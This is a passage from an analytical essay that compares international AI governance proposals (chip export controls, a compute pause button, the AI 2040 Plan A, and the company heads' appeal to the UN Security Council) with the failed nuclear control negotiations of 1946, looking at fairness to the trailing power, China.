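| Economic value | Uncertain | Already large | Stronger, because limits cost more |
| Evidence of danger | Plain after Hiroshima | Harder to see | Stronger, because a warning can look like a pretext |
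| Checking compliance | Easier, with little disruption to industry | Harder | Stronger, because inspectors need to see more |
| Strategic value | Levels off | No obvious limit | Stronger, because being behind may never be safe |

The last row probably matters most. Once a country can survive a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker, extra bombs add little, so the Soviet Union could eventually accept limits without fearing for its survival. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) likewise argues that a country either has the bomb or does not, whereas the advantage from AI comes in degrees. If no amount of AI is enough, the mutual vulnerability that made the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible may be much harder to reach.

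The economic difference makes Blackett's argument about Soviet electricity relevant again. His argument relied on forecasts, but a limit on AI would restrict an industry that already exists, so Chinese officials would not need a forecast to see the cost.

Some kinds of AI resemble atomic energy. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks a nuclear-style international structure may suit AI that is seriously dangerous, takes substantial resources to acquire and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. The largest AI models meet the last two conditions, because companies train them on many thousands of specialised chips in big data centres. Many proposals therefore treat chips, or the processing power they supply ("compute"), much as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report treated uranium.

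Hatz notes two limits to the comparison that advocates of controlling chips have themselves pointed out. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Uranium also has no equivalent of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, which anyone can copy once they are public. Copying also makes it harder for a leading power to disarm convincingly. Inspectors could have weighed the plutonium from American bombs, but a company could delete a model in front of them and keep a copy elsewhere. Beijing would therefore have even more reason than Moscow did to doubt a promise to disarm as the final step.

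It is also hard to say which AI systems a treaty should forbid. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out that countries can run ordinary power reactors while agreeing not to enrich uranium, but no single capability separates peaceful AI from harmful AI. A system that helps chemists design medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that the nuclear line was never clear either, and that most proliferation crises were disputes over where it lay. States adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. The American plan of 1946 supports this argument, since its line between safe and dangerous reactors depended on denaturing. But if negotiators have to draw the line, the trailing power will worry about who they are.

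### Chip rules and the Chinese complaint

The United States has not proposed an AI counterpart to the Atomic Development Authority. Instead, it has used export controls since October 2022 to limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, tightening and loosening the rules several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a broader "AI Diffusion Rule", which would have given close allies nearly unrestricted access to chips, capped sales to most other countries and excluded China. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, two days before it was due to take effect. According to NIPP, an American defence think tank, the Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

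These rules resemble the secret American purchases of Congo uranium more than they resemble the Baruch Plan. They keep a vital material from a rival, offer nothing in return, and give the rival a reason to become self-sufficient. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025), which calls for President Trump to strike an "AI deal" with Beijing, notes that China has spent a decade investing heavily in its own chip supply chain.

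The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative, issued in October 2023, says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. It opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back, and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt the supply of AI components. Vyshinsky made a similar complaint in 1954 about a "privileged position" in atomic energy.

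The complaint became sharper in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote that pacing AI would require cooperation with China. But he also warned that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" to the world, and wanted the United States to keep its edge by continuing to restrict chips and chipmaking equipment. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington to crack down on smuggling and on the remote use of data centres outside China.

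Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. The ministry said all parties should work together.

Beijing had a stronger case against Amodei's proposal than Moscow had against Baruch's. Baruch offered to give up the American bombs at the end of the process. Amodei asked China to cooperate in a slowdown while the United States kept denying it the best chips, and he openly said that the restrictions were meant to preserve the American lead. Like Acheson's committee, he could answer that a leading power should not disarm before it knows that its rival will comply. But he was writing as a private citizen, and Castillo and Chan report that the next day Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins" and played down the calls for a slowdown.

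Like Molotov's speeches, Chinese statements of this kind are meant for foreigners, and researchers have no secret cables to compare them with. The head of the Ministry of State Security has publicly called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, so Chinese officials are not simply denying the danger. A government can worry about AI and still suspect that a foreign plan to control the technology is meant to hold its country back.

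### An organisation in Shanghai

Unlike the Soviet Union in 1946, China has set up an international body of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. The organisation will be based in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

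These aims are far more modest than those of the Atomic Development Authority. An organisation that promotes cooperation places few obligations on its host, and it lets Beijing offer other countries a share in a technology that American export rules might deny them. But if it ever gained power over AI development, Washington could raise the Soviet objection, because the organisation would be based in China's largest city and its founding members would include several of China's friends. Voting rules would then matter a great deal, as they did in 1946.

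The organisation could also answer a complaint from countries that are neither leading nor close behind. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, cites a United Nations report that examined some of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI. The seven rich countries of the G7 had joined all of them, and more than a hundred countries had joined none. Chesterman adds that many developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about missing out on it.

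### The company heads at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the UN Security Council to set safeguards on AI. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes Altman as warning that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Both said the power of AI should not end up with one company or one country. Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing them for misuse and loss of control.

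This appeal would have worried Gromyko less than the Baruch Plan did. The companies would keep their data centres. Testers would need access to models, which is far less intrusive than surveying a whole country. China also has a veto in the Security Council, as the Soviet Union did, so an American majority could not use the Council to condemn China.

The appeal said less about the balance of power. Standards for testing would let American companies keep their existing models and the United States keep its advantage in chips. If the arrangement collapsed, Washington would have lost almost nothing. China would also have lost little, unless testing had exposed its secrets or the standards had delayed its companies more than their American rivals.

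The American government opposed the idea anyway. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure", and offered allies and partners a share in the benefits of American technology. Washington, which had itself proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, turned down a request from the heads of two leading American companies.

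Fu Cong, the Chinese ambassador, also wanted countries to be free to choose their own technology. He warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" and against powers that seek "digital hegemony", and recommended open-source models, which developers publish for others to use and adapt. Open-source models suit China's interests as well as its principles, because Chinese companies publish many of the best ones they make, and every free copy makes the leading companies' closed models less valuable. The ban on atomic bombs that Gromyko proposed in 1946 had a similar appeal for Moscow.

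### A pause button in the chips

A more detailed proposal would control the chips themselves. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. It would combine three kinds of control:

- limits built into the chips, including licences that a chip needs in order to run;
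- a global registry that follows chips from the factory to the user;
- export controls and quotas on chip production.

The sequence would favour the leading power, because buyers would have to reveal who they were and where their chips were while the United States and its allies still dominated the supply of the most advanced chips. A Chinese official would also want to know who issued the licences. If an American company or an agency under American influence controlled them, it might be able to shut down Chinese data centres without sending an inspector, which would be more power than Gromyko feared an international trust would have.

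A limit on training would also preserve the existing order. Developers measure training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the individual calculations a computer performs. Al Ramiah and colleagues write that regulatory proposals often cite a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP. Outside estimates suggest that OpenAI used about twice that amount to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Unless the treaty also dealt with existing models, American companies could keep using systems that nobody else could lawfully match.

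The ceiling would have to fall over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If efficiency doubled every year, a developer would need only 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years to do what had required 10²⁵ at the start, so the ceiling would have to fall by three quarters to have the same effect. The authors suggest that experts meet regularly to revise it, and that regulators have the power to act quickly. Quick revision makes sense technically, but it would let a small body outlaw work that had been legal the month before, and Vyshinsky had a similar fear about atomic quotas.

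The authors set out to explain what a pause would require, without assuming that governments are ready to agree to one. A fairer version could have China and the United States hold the keys jointly, or count existing models against each country's allowance. But joint keys would give each country a veto over the other's data centres, and the United States might object to that as much as China would object to the United States holding the keys alone.

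### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the American researchers of the AI Futures Project, makes the most generous offer to the trailing power. Under its recommended Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, until 2040 rather than race to build it. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

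In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Rodriguez and Cox describe a plan in which each country first declares its computing infrastructure and the whole world pauses the training of new models. After long negotiations, training would resume under rules that oblige the leading companies to publish their algorithms. Each country would regulate its own companies and the others would verify the results, without a single global regulator. Rodriguez and Cox say this is feasible because about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare.

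Plan A reverses the most one-sided feature of the American plan of 1946, the order of disclosure. Both countries declare their data centres at the same stage, and the leading companies then give away the most, because their research is the most valuable. They could not take it back if the deal collapsed, so the United States would bear most of the irreversible loss.

Beijing would also object less to the ownership terms, since Chinese companies would stay Chinese. Plan A's approach to ownership is closer to the Soviet proposals of 1947, which combined national plants with international checks, than to the majority plan. But it would require much more openness than Moscow ever offered. Its rules on publishing research would apply to every leading company, and a government that uses AI for surveillance or weapons might find them as hard to accept as Stalin would have found foreign geologists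 on Soviet territory.

Punishment would not depend on a vote, because the plan deliberately creates "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can destroy the other's data centres if it is willing to lose its own. Both sides would get the kind of map of targets that Vyshinsky complained about, and each would rely on it to deter the other from cheating. This is fairer than what Moscow faced in 1946, but it is also dangerous, because a minor dispute might escalate into an attack, and countries unable to strike back would have no such protection.

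The plan is weakest on how the parties would make decisions. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan details the stalemate and how to make computing power visible, but lacks decision procedures and so contains only half of a deal. If both governments must agree before training resumes, either can prolong the pause, and a long deadlock would preserve the American lead that publication was supposed to reduce. If a wider group decides by majority, the parties again face the old question of who has the votes.

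Secret projects are another risk. The scenario assumes that a covert project would have the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, a powerful AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, out of about 200 million worldwide. With only a quarter of one per cent of the total, it would probably progress slowly. But it could use all the published research, and the estimate depends on governments finding nearly all the other chips.

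| | Company heads' appeal | Compute Pause Button | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who discloses first | Companies, when others test their models | Buyers of chips | Both countries declare data centres, then companies publish research |
| Who runs the key facilities | The companies | Their owners, within limits built into the chips | The companies, under national regulators |
| Who commands the votes | The Security Council, with vetoes | Experts would revise the ceiling | Unclear |
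| Who can be punished | For governments to decide | Buyers and data centres, by fines or loss of chips | Either power, by attacks on its data centres |
| What each side holds if it fails | The United States keeps its lead, and China loses little | The United States keeps its older models and its hold on chips | Early on, the American lead survives. Later, China keeps the published research |

Plan A gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks these are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. But a deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment". The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem in 1946, though this time the people proposing the attractive terms have no power to offer them. Kratsios's answer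 to the company heads suggests that Friedman is right about Washington, at least for now.

### A narrower lead

The obvious reply to the Soviet objection is that America has a much smaller lead to entrench in AI than it had in atomic technology in 1946. Castillo and Chan report that Chinese AI models are often cheaper than advanced American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. Horowitz and Kahn expect any country's dominance in AI to be temporary, and point out that smugglers have brought restricted chips into China.

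A narrow lead makes a fair bargain easier, because two nearly equal countries can give up much the same thing at the same time. Zaidi and Dafoe thought this would have helped in 1946. But a slowdown can prolong even a short lead. If China were six months behind and a treaty cut the pace of progress in both countries to a quarter, without any sharing of research, Chinese companies would need two years to reach the point where the Americans stood when the treaty began. Under a complete halt, they would never reach it.

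That is why Plan A's fairness depends so much on publishing research. It is also why American officials may not be more generous when their lead is narrow. If AI soon speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could matter more than a lead of several years did in the 1940s, and officials would be reluctant to give it up.

### Companies and a shared danger

One part of the Soviet charge is weaker when applied to AI, because Truman's government owned the atomic plants and could have handed them over, whereas private companies own most of the leading AI systems. Chesterman thinks the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power. He notes that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked. In 2021 Google spent about 1.5 billion dollars on DeepMind, its AI laboratory, as much as the American government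 allocated to academic AI research outside defence. A treaty that restrained these companies would restrain those who hold most of the American lead, and they might resist it more than China would.

This gives Beijing little reassurance, because Washington can still direct the companies, as it has done through its chip rules. Gromyko's claim about American monopolies would be more plausible for AI than it was for atomic energy, because American companies own the leading models and would probably supply many of the experts writing the standards.

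Private ownership of AI might make violations easier to punish, though. A regulator can fine a company or cut off its chips without starting a war, whereas enforcing Baruch's penalties against a great power could have started one. The company's government would still have to cooperate, and Washington and Beijing would be tempted to protect their leading AI companies.

Advanced AI may threaten the country that builds it, which is the strongest reason to expect a different outcome. An American bomb endangered the Soviet Union far more than the United States, so the United States could keep its bombs and feel safer. If a company lost control of a superintelligent system, its country would suffer along with everyone else. A leading power that believed this would have a selfish reason to stop, and its rival would have more reason to trust a promise to do so.

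How much this changes the bargain depends on how likely each government thinks the disaster is. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, keeping a fair deal at 60 and losing control of AI at minus 1,000, and expects to win if it breaks the deal and avoids disaster. If *p* is the chance of disaster, breaking the deal is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, which is more than 60 only when *p* is below about 3.6 per cent. The government would therefore break the deal if it put the risk at 1 per cent, but keep it if it put the risk at 10 per cent.

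The numbers are invented, but they show why a shared danger helps only if both governments believe in it. Hiroshima had already shown everyone what an atomic bomb could do. There has been no AI disaster on that scale, so a government that thinks the risk is tiny may suspect a rival of exaggerating it to win a pause. The common tests that Amodei asked for could help, because both governments could watch the same model fail the same test without giving up their chips or research.
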